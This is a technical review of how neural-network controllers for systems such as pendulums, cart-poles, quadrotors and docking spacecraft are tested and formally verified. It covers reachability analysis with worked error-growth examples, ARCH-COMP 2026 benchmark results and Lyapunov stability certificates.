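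If the controller brings the pendulum to rest slightly away from upright, convergence to the upright position cannot be proved, because it does not happen. A proof of safety or of reaching a goal can still succeed if the permitted region is wide enough. One can also prove convergence to the point where the pendulum actually rests, or rule out the offset in advance. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) rules it out for a pendulum by fixing the network's bias terms at zero, so that the torque at the upright position is exactly zero. If the pendulum never rests but keeps rocking slightly, the most one can prove is that it enters a small region around the target and stays there.

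### Poor control in rarely visited states

Rarely visited states have little influence on the weights of a PPO policy. As the policy improves, it spends less time in awkward positions, so its behaviour there is largely a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller for balancing a pole on a cart from a much wider range of starting states than it was trained on. They trained the controller, a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 36 and 10 neurons, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO. Every training run started with all four state variables (the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities) between −0.08 and 0.08. The reward was 1 for each step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre and the pole within 0.2 rad of upright. Xu and Tran then simulated 40 seconds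 from each of 80,979 starting states, with velocities of up to 10 in either direction. The controller succeeded from 46,178 of them, or 57 per cent.

That percentage does not measure the size of the region of attraction, because Xu and Tran chose most of their starting states near ones that had already succeeded, to find the region's outer edge. They sampled so little near the centre that their map has a hole there, and they assumed that the states in it are safe. Some failures were also unavoidable, since no controller could save a cart that starts near the end of its track moving outwards at 10 m/s.

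When Xu and Tran tapped the pole on the real machine, the controller recovered much faster from taps in one direction than in the other, even though the cart and pole are symmetric. Nothing in the reward required the network to treat the two sides alike.

Random starts can miss rare failures, so other researchers search for them. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) tested a PPO controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained for a million steps to balance a pendulum. They added small random disturbances to the torque at each of the 50 steps of a run and looked for sequences that tip the pendulum past 0.5 rad, where the motor is too weak to bring it back. Their method computes how each disturbance affects the run and uses these gradients to steer the sampling towards failures. It found failures more efficiently than sampling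 without gradients, and found a wider variety of them. These failures show how little margin the controller has in some states, but they do not refute a claim about the undisturbed pendulum.

Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, search over starting states instead. They choose a radius around the target, use the gradient to find the starting state within it that leaves the system furthest from the target after a fixed time, and adjust the radius until even that state ends close to the target. For the pendulum controller from *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints*, which may have been trained with a policy-gradient method other than PPO, the search gave a region several times larger than the proven one, which was too cautious. For a cart-pole controller trained with SAC, the search gave a region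 that included some starting states from which the controller failed.

Controllers for small systems do not always fail in rare states. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) ran pretrained controllers from many starting states and plotted where they ended up. A SAC controller for Gymnasium's pendulum brought every run to the upright position, as far as the plot could resolve. Gymnasium starts its pendulum runs at every angle, which probably helps. With a TD3 controller for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, many runs gathered away from the landing pad, in places whose combined pull was, by their measure, 3.9 times that of the pad. The average reward does not reveal such traps. Nasir and Zenati examined only starts in which the lander is upright and motionless.

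If a claim fails because of one bad state, the researcher can weaken the claim by shrinking the set of initial states, or retrain the controller. States that the real system never reaches can also prevent a proof. A Lyapunov proof checks its inequality at every state in a region, including those never visited in training. A reachability tool's over-approximation can spread into states where the network's output is close to arbitrary. The tool must then include those torques, which makes the next set even larger, and the run can end in *unknown*.

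## How is a guarantee over a fixed time computed, and where does it lose precision?

To prove that the pendulum stays within its limits for one second, a tool has to follow the whole set of starting states through the closed loop. This is forward reachability analysis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure that most tools for neural network controllers follow:

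1. Take a set that contains every state the system can be in now.
2. Compute a set that contains every torque the network can output for those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the next control period under those torques, and compare it with the unsafe set.
4. Use the states at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat.

The competition's pendulum requirement takes 20 rounds of this computation. If the set at one step contains every state the system can occupy, the set computed from it contains every possible successor, so the proof is sound however rough the enclosures are. But the errors build up, because each step also computes torques and successors for states in the set that no real run reaches.

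### Bounding the network's output

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. For each weighted sum, it combines the inputs' lower and upper ends in the least favourable way. It then passes both ends of the result through the activation function. This is fast but often crude. Consider a tiny network with two ReLU neurons and one input x between −1 and 1:

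N(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

The true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation bounds the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 2. An output of −1 would require x to be −1 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines, so that the bounds remain functions of the input. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If both are positive the neuron outputs z, and if both are negative it outputs 0, so no approximation is necessary. A neuron whose range includes zero is called unstable, and its enclosure, as Li and colleagues give it, is

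αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1, and 0.05 if z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, combines these lines by working backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a single linear function, whose minimum over a box is easy to find. The lines depend on each neuron's range, which CROWN finds by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

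In the tiny network, the first neuron equals x + 1, and the second lies between αx and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's upper bound from the first neuron gives the output's lower bound, x + 1 − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.5, which is never below 0. Subtracting its lower bound with α = 1 gives the output's upper bound, x + 1 − x = 1. CROWN therefore finds the exact range, 0 to 1. With α = 0, the upper bound would be 2, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α.

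The tanh function needs different lines because it curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. Where z is always positive, the straight line joining the ends of the curve is a lower bound, and any tangent is an upper bound. Where z is always negative, the joining line is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the range includes zero, a suitable upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it to the right of zero, and the lower line mirrors this. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, the two lines are 0.018 apart. For z between −3 and 3, a range six times as wide, they are 0.65 apart, about 35 times as far.

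Exact answers are possible for ReLU networks, but they can take a long time to compute. Each unstable neuron is either on or off, and once all of them are fixed the network is linear. The competition's pendulum network has 50 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10¹⁵. Mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method for problems with yes-or-no choices, can find the answer without trying every pattern. Even so, exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Everett notes. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

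NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks with two inputs are much easier because most on-off patterns never occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, divide a two-dimensional input region into the exact pieces on which the network is linear, and use these to check a pendulum controller step by step. In a closed loop, however, the on-off choices multiply over time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of an exact reachable set grows with the total number of unstable neurons, which depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

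### Bounding the plant's motion

The motor holds its torque during a control period, so the plant follows a differential equation with a constant input. The tool has to enclose the motion throughout the period, because the pendulum could cross a limit and return between two readings.

Many tools do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I, called the remainder, such that p + I always contains the true value. For θ between −0.1 and 0.1, sin θ equals θ to within 0.00017. Using θ − θ³/6 instead reduces the error to less than a ten-millionth. If θ ranges from −1 to 1, the same polynomial needs a remainder of about ±0.008, so Taylor models work best on small sets.

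For the plant's motion, the polynomial's variables are the initial state and the time. A tool can find a valid remainder by proposing one and substituting the whole Taylor model into the integral form of the equation:

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), T) ds

Here f gives the rates of change. If the result fits inside the proposed enclosure, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solutions do too. Otherwise the tool tries a larger remainder or a shorter time step.

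Other tools describe sets as zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A linear map turns it into another zonotope without error. Polynomial zonotopes, which Xie and Alanwar use, also allow products of these numbers, so they can describe curved sets.

### Twenty steps with the pendulum

A simple controller shows how the sets grow. Take the competition's pendulum, Euler steps of 0.05 s and the torque

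T = −(θ + 0.5ω)

where ω is short for the angular velocity θ̇. The starting states are all those with θ and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. This controller is linear, so its own output is easy to bound exactly, and any loss of precision comes from the way the tool combines controller and plant.

Over the starting box, the torque ranges from −0.15 to 0.15. The next angular velocity is ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4T. A tool that treats the torque as independent of the state adds the three largest values:

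0.1 + 0.010 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.170

This puts the next ω between −0.170 and 0.170. But the state θ = ω = 0.1 would have to receive a torque of 0.15, when the controller gives it −0.15. Substituting the formula for T before looking for the largest value keeps the dependence:

ω becomes 0.8ω + 0.1 sin θ − 0.4θ

The largest value now occurs at ω = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, where it is 0.08 − 0.010 + 0.04 = 0.110, which is the exact limit. The next θ lies between −0.105 and 0.105 in both calculations.

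To see what happens over many steps, replace sin θ by θ, which is accurate to 0.0002 for these angles. The closed loop becomes

θ becomes θ + 0.05ω

ω becomes −0.3θ + 0.8ω

The long-run growth of such a linear system depends on its eigenvalues, the solutions λ of λ² − 1.8λ + 0.815 = 0. Here 1.8 is the sum of the diagonal coefficients, 1 and 0.8, and 0.815 is the determinant, 1 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3. The eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.07i, both with magnitude √0.815 ≈ 0.903, so the true set shrinks by a factor of about 0.90 per step.

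Now suppose that the tool keeps the dependence within each step but stores the result as a box, with θ between −a and a and ω between −b and b. The worst case combines the signs unfavourably, so −0.3 acts like +0.3:

a becomes a + 0.05b

b becomes 0.3a + 0.8b

The equation for λ is now λ² − 1.8λ + 0.785 = 0, and its larger solution is 1.058, so the boxes grow by about 6 per cent per step even though the true set shrinks.

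If the tool also ignores the dependence, the rule for a stays the same, but b becomes b + 0.1a + 0.4(a + 0.5b) = 0.5a + 1.2b. This gives λ² − 2.2λ + 1.175 = 0, whose larger solution is 1.287.

The table shows the results after 20 steps, or one second. The last two columns come from applying the rules 20 times to the starting box. They also depend on the set's shape, so they are not exactly 0.1 times the growth factor.

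| Set | Factor per step | Factor over 20 steps | θ after 20 steps | ω after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True set | 0.903 | 0.13 | ±0.027 | ±0.073 |
| Boxes, dependence kept within each step | 1.058 | 3.1 | ±0.30 | ±0.35 |
| Boxes, dependence ignored | 1.287 | 156 | ±5.7 | ±33 |

The real pendulum ends within 2 degrees of upright, but the boxes that keep the dependence allow a lean of 17 degrees, and those that ignore it allow almost a full turn in either direction. If θ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for one second, the tool that keeps the dependence proves that it does, and the other tool returns *unknown*. Over a longer time, both tools fail to prove it. The boxes that keep the dependence cross 0.5 at the 29th step, when the real pendulum is almost still.

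### Lost dependence and the wrapping effect

The difference between 1.287 and 1.058 comes from the dependency problem. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) explains that many methods treat each appearance of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable. In the example, θ and ω each appear once directly and once through the torque.

Everett measured the effect on a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line by a controller network with two layers of five neurons. The error is the area of the computed rectangle divided by that of the smallest rectangle around simulated states, minus 1. Two methods that bounded the network first and then applied the extreme torques to every state had errors of 70,218 and 654,556. A method that inserted the network's linear bounds into the plant's equation before maximising had an error of 1,590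 and was faster than both.

Tight bounds on the network alone are therefore not enough. Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, with a Taylor-model tool for the plant, passing only the range of possible control inputs between them. This combination returned *unknown* on 27 of the 29 problems in their main comparison. POLAR-Express, which carries polynomials in the initial state through both the network and the plant, settled all 29. Part of the gap may come from how well the researchers tuned each tool, but the worked example shows how passing only a range can cause such failures.

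The wrapping effect accounts for the remaining difference, between 1.058 and 0.903. After one step of the linearised loop, the true set is a slanted parallelogram. The state that reaches θ = 0.105 has ω = 0.05, and the state that reaches ω = −0.110 has θ = 0.095. The box around the parallelogram also contains the corner θ = 0.105, ω = −0.110, which no run reaches. The next step starts from the whole box, although the parallelogram fills only 71 per cent of it.

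*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) illustrates wrapping with a square that rotates without changing size. An upright box drawn around the square after a rotation by φ is |cos φ| + |sin φ| times as wide as the square. A quarter turn in one step leaves the width unchanged, but two 45-degree steps, with a new box drawn after each, double it, and many tiny steps multiply it by about 4.8. Frequent re-boxing can therefore lose more precision than a few large steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) similarly reports that errors accumulating at every step make faster controllers harder to verify.

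Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives the general rule for linear systems. Growth in the true states depends on the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the system's matrix, while growth in the box widths depends on the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For Revol's example of a digital filter, these values are 0.949 and 2.208. The filter's output settles near 14, but the computed interval is more than 100 wide after 10 steps and more than 300,000 wide after 20.

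One remedy is to draw boxes less often. If a tool combines ten steps of the pendulum into a single linear map before drawing a box, the boxes shrink to 0.87 times their size every ten steps instead of growing. After 20 steps, the box bounds θ within ±0.07. With a real network, combining steps makes the problem larger and harder. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the step-by-step approach concrete reachability and the combined approach symbolic reachability.

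Tools can also use a shape that fits the set of states more closely. Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, rotates the coordinate axes along with the set, so the box around it contains less extra space. A zonotope would follow the linearised pendulum's set of states exactly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses shared symbols to keep the linear dependence between the network and the plant as the set moves around the loop.

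None of these shapes removes the problem. Nonlinearities in the network and the plant add new error terms at every step, and a tool has to merge some of them to keep the description manageable. Taylor models also suffer from wrapping, because they handle their remainders with ordinary interval arithmetic. POLAR-Express delays this within the network by storing each remainder with the matrices that act on it and computing an interval only at the end. Another technique, shrink wrapping, moves the remainder back into the polynomial part. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), the box version helps in low dimensions but tends to introduce large errors in high ones.

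### Steep and saturating networks

A steep controller makes both problems worse. Suppose the controller in the example pushes twice as hard, so that T = −(2θ + ω). The real pendulum settles faster, with a factor of 0.87 per step instead of 0.90. But boxes that keep the dependence now grow by a factor of 1.07 per step, and boxes that ignore it grow by a factor of 1.49, or about 3,000-fold over 20 steps. The range of possible torques doubles, which widens the boxes that ignore the dependence. The coefficient −0.3 also becomes −0.7, so each step slants the set more and leaves more empty space in the corners of the box.

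Steepness also loosens the bounds on the network itself. Suppose a controller has a single neuron, T = −tanh(z), and multiplying its weights by six widens the range of z from ±0.5 to ±3. The uncertainty in the torque around the linear part then rises from ±0.009 to ±0.32. Over one control period, this uncertainty adds 0.13 to the possible size of ω, up from 0.004 with the original weights. That increase of 0.13 is larger than the whole starting range in the example.

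Taylor polynomials also approximate steep functions poorly. The expansion of tanh(z) around zero converges only for z between about −1.57 and 1.57, and beyond that a higher degree makes the fit worse. For a neuron that computes tanh(10x), the range shrinks to x between about −0.157 and 0.157. Xie and Alanwar prove that such a limit caps the size of the set that a Taylor expansion can certify, whatever its degree. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function related to tanh, the cap is tightest where the function switches between its two levels. They replace the Taylor expansion with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole set instead of around one point. This removes the cap, although wider sets still need a higher degree.

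Saturation causes different problems. If every state in a set receives the maximum torque, nothing brings neighbouring states closer together, so near upright the true set grows by about 7 per cent per step, as it would with no controller. When the set reaches the region where the torque drops below its limit, it bends because some states receive the full torque and others receive less. A box or an ordinary zonotope then has to cover the empty space inside the bend.

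### Splitting and its cost

If the enclosure is too loose, the tool can divide the initial states into smaller boxes, follow each one and combine the results. On a smaller box, more ReLU neurons are either on for every input or off for every input, and the lines that bound a tanh curve are closer together. In Everett's experiment, dividing the initial set into 16 pieces reduced the error from 1,590 to 34 and increased the running time from 0.017 to 0.26 seconds. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, run without splitting, had an error of 207 and took 43 seconds.

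In the linearised pendulum example, splitting the starting box helps because each piece starts smaller and its centre follows a real run. The growth factors stay the same. Suppose the tool has to prove that ω is between −0.1 and 0.1 after 20 steps. If it keeps the dependence within each step, it needs to divide each side of the box into only 11 parts, or 121 pieces in total. If it ignores the dependence, it needs about 1,214 parts per side, or about 1.5 million pieces.

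A tool can also split an unstable ReLU neuron's range at zero, which gives two cases that are both exactly linear. Splitting k neurons this way can produce 2ᵏ cases, so the method works best when few neurons are unstable.

Splitting the initial states takes more computation when a state has more variables. Dividing each of n dimensions into k parts gives kⁿ boxes, so eleven parts per dimension mean 121 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables, 14,641 for a cart and pole with four, and about 3 trillion for a drone with twelve.

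Tools reduce the number of pieces by splitting only where it is likely to help. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts the side with the largest product. Everett's method compares each piece's computed outputs with the range covered by simulated runs. It first splits the piece whose outputs extend furthest beyond that range, and it stops splitting a piece once its outputs lie within the range. Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. These techniques make many more problems practical to solve, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting therefore works best when the state has few dimensions, or when only a few of them are uncertain at the start.

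## How far do current tools get on the standard benchmarks?

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the pendulum example, runs reachability tools on a shared set of problems every year. Four tools took part in 2026. CORA describes sets of states with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach uses CROWN's linear bounds for the network and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes and can only analyse controllers that respond continuously rather than once per control period.

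The competition has 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or requirements, for a total of 23 problems. Each team decides which ones to attempt and tunes its tool for each, including how many pieces it splits the initial states into. The running times don't include this tuning. All the tools run on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the aim is to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them.

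Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23 problems, verifying 14 and falsifying 7. That total slightly overstates their ability, because eight of the problems are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance task, each of which takes CORA or CROWN-Reach less than half a second. The two unsettled problems are CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart, and a spacecraft docking task.

The table gives the results for five of the benchmarks. The number of pieces appears where the team reported splitting the initial states.

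| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s, 12 pieces |
| Double pendulum, wide limits | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Double pendulum, narrow limits | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | verified only on a tiny initial set, 10 s |
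| CartPole | verified only on a reduced initial set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |
| Docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | verified only on a reduced initial set, 7 s |

### From two state variables to twelve

The single pendulum is now easy for these three tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that a fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 and also verified the pendulum, but needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds.

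The double pendulum has a second link on top of the first and a motor for each. Both angles start between 1 and 1.3 rad, and both angular velocities start in the same range in rad/s, so the links are already leaning steeply and falling. The network that the organisers call "less robust" has to keep all four values between −1.7 and 2 for a second, and it does. The one they call "more robust" has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails. Each makes 20 decisions, because the second network has a shorter control period. These results don't show that the names are wrong, since the two networks face different limits.

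JuliaReach needed only one run to refute the second claim. It started all four values at 1.3, the highest corner of the initial set, and found a violation within 18 control periods. Proving the first claim took CROWN-Reach about 100 times as long as the single pendulum did, and JuliaReach about 200 times as long.

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but CORA verified it in 33 seconds. The controller has three layers of 64 neurons and makes 50 decisions over 5 seconds of flight, in which it must bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The three positions and three velocities can each start anywhere within ±0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split four of the six uncertain ranges and took 58 minutes, even though it analysed the pieces in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only after its team cut each range to ±0.004,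 which left a trillionth of the original volume of starting states.

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not verify the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute.

### CartPole and its 500 decisions

CartPole has only four state variables. The cart starts within 0.1 m of the middle of its rail and the pole within 0.1 rad of upright, with both velocities within ±0.05. Between 8 and 10 seconds into the run, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must stay within ±0.001. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 control steps.

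CORA verified this requirement after its team reduced each initial range to 40 per cent of its width, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned *unknown* on the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps may make the enclosures too loose.

Small errors compound over many steps. If every step makes the computed set 1 per cent wider relative to the true one, the computed set is 22 per cent too wide after 20 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500. To fit inside CartPole's narrow target, the range of possible angles has to shrink a hundredfold in the first 8 seconds, or by about 1.1 per cent per step, so a tool whose sets stay the same size cannot prove that the angles end up inside the target, however long it runs.

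But the number of steps cannot fully explain the failure, because CORA completed all 500 from the smaller initial set. Errors from nonlinearity fall faster than the size of the set. For example, the error from replacing sin θ by θ is about 16 times smaller for angles within 0.04 rad than for angles within 0.1 rad. When the initial errors are smaller, the controller's stabilising effect can outweigh them, and the set keeps shrinking.

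GoTube, a statistical tool, passed the full CartPole problem in 40 seconds in 2024. Its developers say that it does not accumulate errors from one time step to the next, so its success suggests that the controller meets the requirement and that the other tools fail because of accumulated error. However, GoTube's result is not a proof, because its enclosure is valid only up to a chosen level of confidence, which was 90 per cent in the competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). The report's tables mark GoTube's successes as verified, with the same tick as the formal proofs.

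### Why docking remains unsolved

In the docking task, a small spacecraft approaches another one. It starts between 70 and 106 m away along each of two axes, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s along each. The requirement concerns only its speed on the way. For 40 seconds, with one decision per second, it must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

where n = 0.001027 per second is the rate at which the target spacecraft orbits. The closer the spacecraft gets, the more slowly it has to move.

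Sasaki and colleagues blame this requirement for the failures, and say the plant and the controller are comparatively simple. The requirement involves speed and distance, which are both square roots of sums of squares, whereas the other benchmarks set upper and lower limits on the state variables or on linear combinations of them.

CORA's result suggests another cause. Its simulated runs look stable, but its reachable set explodes over the 40 seconds. The plot shows this in the spacecraft's position, which CORA computes without using the speed limit, so a simpler requirement would not have made that set any smaller.

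Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, remove almost all of the nonlinearity from the requirement by replacing each square root with a piecewise linear formula. They project the velocity onto 400 evenly spaced directions and take the largest result, which is never above the true speed and at most 0.003 per cent below it. Dividing by cos(π/400) turns this into an upper bound. They treat distance the same way, using the lower bound, so any controller that meets the new requirement also meets the original one. The reachability methods they tried still failed on their version of the task.

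The size of the initial set matters too, because some starting states almost break the speed limit. The nearest corner of the set is 70 m away along each axis, a distance of 99 m, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. The fastest start is at 0.396 m/s, which is 0.007 m/s below that limit. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, and its thrusters push with up to 1 N along each axis. If a tool's bounds on the network's output are too loose by 0.1 N on both axes, the possible speed rises by 0.012 m/s in the first second, which is more than the margin, and the proof fails.

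JuliaReach verified the requirement after its team halved the velocity ranges and kept the position ranges unchanged. This lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and raised the smallest margin to 0.205 m/s, about 28 times its previous value. The requirement still contained the square roots, so they do not rule out a proof by themselves. The full initial set probably requires more precision than the tools can yet achieve, and the nonlinear limit makes that precision harder to reach. Similarly, GoTube passed the docking requirement only with an initial set of half the original radius.

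### When the feedback model changes the verdict

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single pendulum with a motor that holds each torque for 0.05 seconds. For the same network, immrax falsified the requirement in 0.03 seconds of computation. Both results are correct because immrax analysed a different closed loop, in which the torque follows the state continuously. Under continuous control, a pendulum that starts from the upper corner of the initial set (θ = 1.175, θ̇ = 0.2) is still at more than 1 rad after half a second, which violates the requirement.

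The slower reaction may help by keeping the motor pulling hard for slightly longer. Suppose the controller pulls hard at first, then eases off by 1 unit of torque per second as the pendulum swings back. A motor that holds each torque lags by 0.025 seconds on average, so it pulls harder by about 0.025 units. The pendulum's equation multiplies torque by 8, which gives an extra acceleration of 0.2 rad/s². Over half a second, this moves the pendulum by about 0.025 rad, ignoring the network's response to the change. A shift of this size could easily decide the verdict, since even with the held torque the requirement fails if the starting angle goes up from 1.175 to 1.2.

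The feedback model does not always matter this much. On the four other problems where immrax's result is clear, it matched the other tools' results. Its result on the sixth, which concerns the attitude of a rotating body, is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list the problem as falsified by immrax in their table but write in the text that immrax verified it.

A proof about continuous feedback therefore cannot replace one about a digital controller, or vice versa. The error can go in either direction, so neither model is conservative in general.

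### Little change since 2025

The 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware, and the four tools that returned in 2026 each reached the same verdicts as in 2025. NNV did not return, but other tools had already settled every problem that it could. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report only one additional verified problem from 2024 to 2025, a navigation task that CORA had previously left as *unknown*.

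The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 2,399 to 825 seconds after its developers reworked their Taylor-model software. Part of this gain reversed an earlier slowdown, since the same proof took 1,520 seconds in 2024, before changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old code. JuliaReach failed to solve the docking and quadrotor problems in all three years because it lacked the necessary precision, which the faster code did not provide.

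These comparisons cover only the tools whose developers entered. POLAR-Express, for example, was not among the entrants in any of the three years.

### Where the controllers came from

Many of the competition's networks learned by imitating other controllers, so its results are less informative about PPO than its list of reinforcement learning tasks might suggest. The table shows the origin of the main networks.

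| Controllers | Origin |
|---|---|
| Single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane | behaviour cloning |
| Attitude control | supervised imitation of a known nonlinear controller |
| Unicycle | imitation of model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant |
| Navigation | reinforcement learning, algorithm not named |
| Docking | reinforcement learning, almost certainly PPO |
| Quadrotor, CartPole | not stated |

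For docking, the organisers refer to the training procedure in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022). *SafeRL*, the code published for those benchmarks, trains its controllers with RLlib, a general library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Mandal and colleagues identify the algorithm as RLlib's version of PPO, and two of them, Ravaioli and Hobbs, also wrote the 2022 paper. The competition's network differs from the original in that its only inputs are position and velocity, and it limits thrust with a smooth tanh function instead of a hard clip. It has two layers of 256 tanh neurons.

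In the three years since they introduced the CartPole benchmark, the organisers have not said that its network came from PPO or a similar algorithm, though CartPole's use as a standard exercise in reinforcement learning might suggest it.

That leaves docking as the only problem in the competition with a known link to PPO, and no tool has solved it on the full initial set. The docking problem has a larger network than the pendulums, an unusual requirement and a very small margin. Any of these could explain the failures, so they are not evidence that PPO makes networks hard to verify. A fair test would compare a PPO network with a cloned one of the same size, on the same plant and with the same requirement, but the competition has no such pair.

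The successes with cloned networks also do not carry over to PPO, because a network that imitates a smooth controller will probably be fairly smooth itself, without the jitter common in PPO controllers.

A PPO controller can dock reliably and still break the speed limit in most of its runs. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) used RLlib's PPO to train docking networks of seven sizes, then simulated 4,000 runs with each, starting at rest within 10 m of the target along each axis. All but the smallest docked in at least 99 per cent of their runs. The share of runs that stayed within the speed limit varied much more. It was 5 per cent for two layers of 32 neurons, 100 per cent for two layers of 64 and 92 per cent for two layers of 200. The paper gives results for only one network of each size, so chance differences in training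 may account for much of this variation.

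## How can a finished controller be proved stable for all time?

Reachability proofs cover only a fixed time. To prove that the pendulum stays up for good, one needs a Lyapunov function.

### Why a falling function gives convergence

Take the target as x = 0 and suppose that the closed loop moves from x to g(x) in one control period. The target has to be a resting point, so g(0) = 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a region D around the target if

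V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in D

V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every other x in D

Suppose a trajectory stays in D and starts where V = V₀. V falls at every step but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would always stay in the set of states where V lies between c and V₀. This set excludes the target, so if it is closed and bounded and g is continuous, each step from a state in it lowers V by at least some fixed amount d > 0. After more than V₀/d steps, V would be negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and because V is zero only at the target, the state approaches the target.

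The argument requires the trajectory to stay in D, which the three conditions do not ensure. The standard remedy, given by Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, is to use a level set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. If the whole level set lies inside D, a trajectory that starts in it can never leave, because leaving would require V to rise above ρ. Every state in the level set therefore converges, and the level set is a certified part of the region of attraction.

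The pendulum example from the reachability calculation shows how this works. The controller was T = −(θ + 0.5ω), and for small angles the closed loop was

θ becomes θ + 0.05ω

ω becomes −0.3θ + 0.8ω

A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = 6θ² + 4θω + ω² = (2θ + ω)² + 2θ²

Each step multiplies V by exactly 0.815. For example, if θ = 1 and ω = 0, V falls from 6 to 4.89. The actual rule contains sin θ instead of θ, but the two differ by at most |θ|³/6. For leans of up to 1 rad, this difference raises the factor to at most 0.84. Since V is never less than 2θ², every state with V ≤ 2 has a lean of at most 1 rad. The ellipse V ≤ 2 is therefore a certified region of attraction for the step-by-step pendulum. It includes leans of up to 1 rad and angular velocities of up to 2.4 rad/s, though not both at once.

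A rectangle could not replace the ellipse, because a state inside it can leave in one step. At θ = 0.95, ω = 2, the lean is below 1 rad, but one step later it is 1.05 rad.

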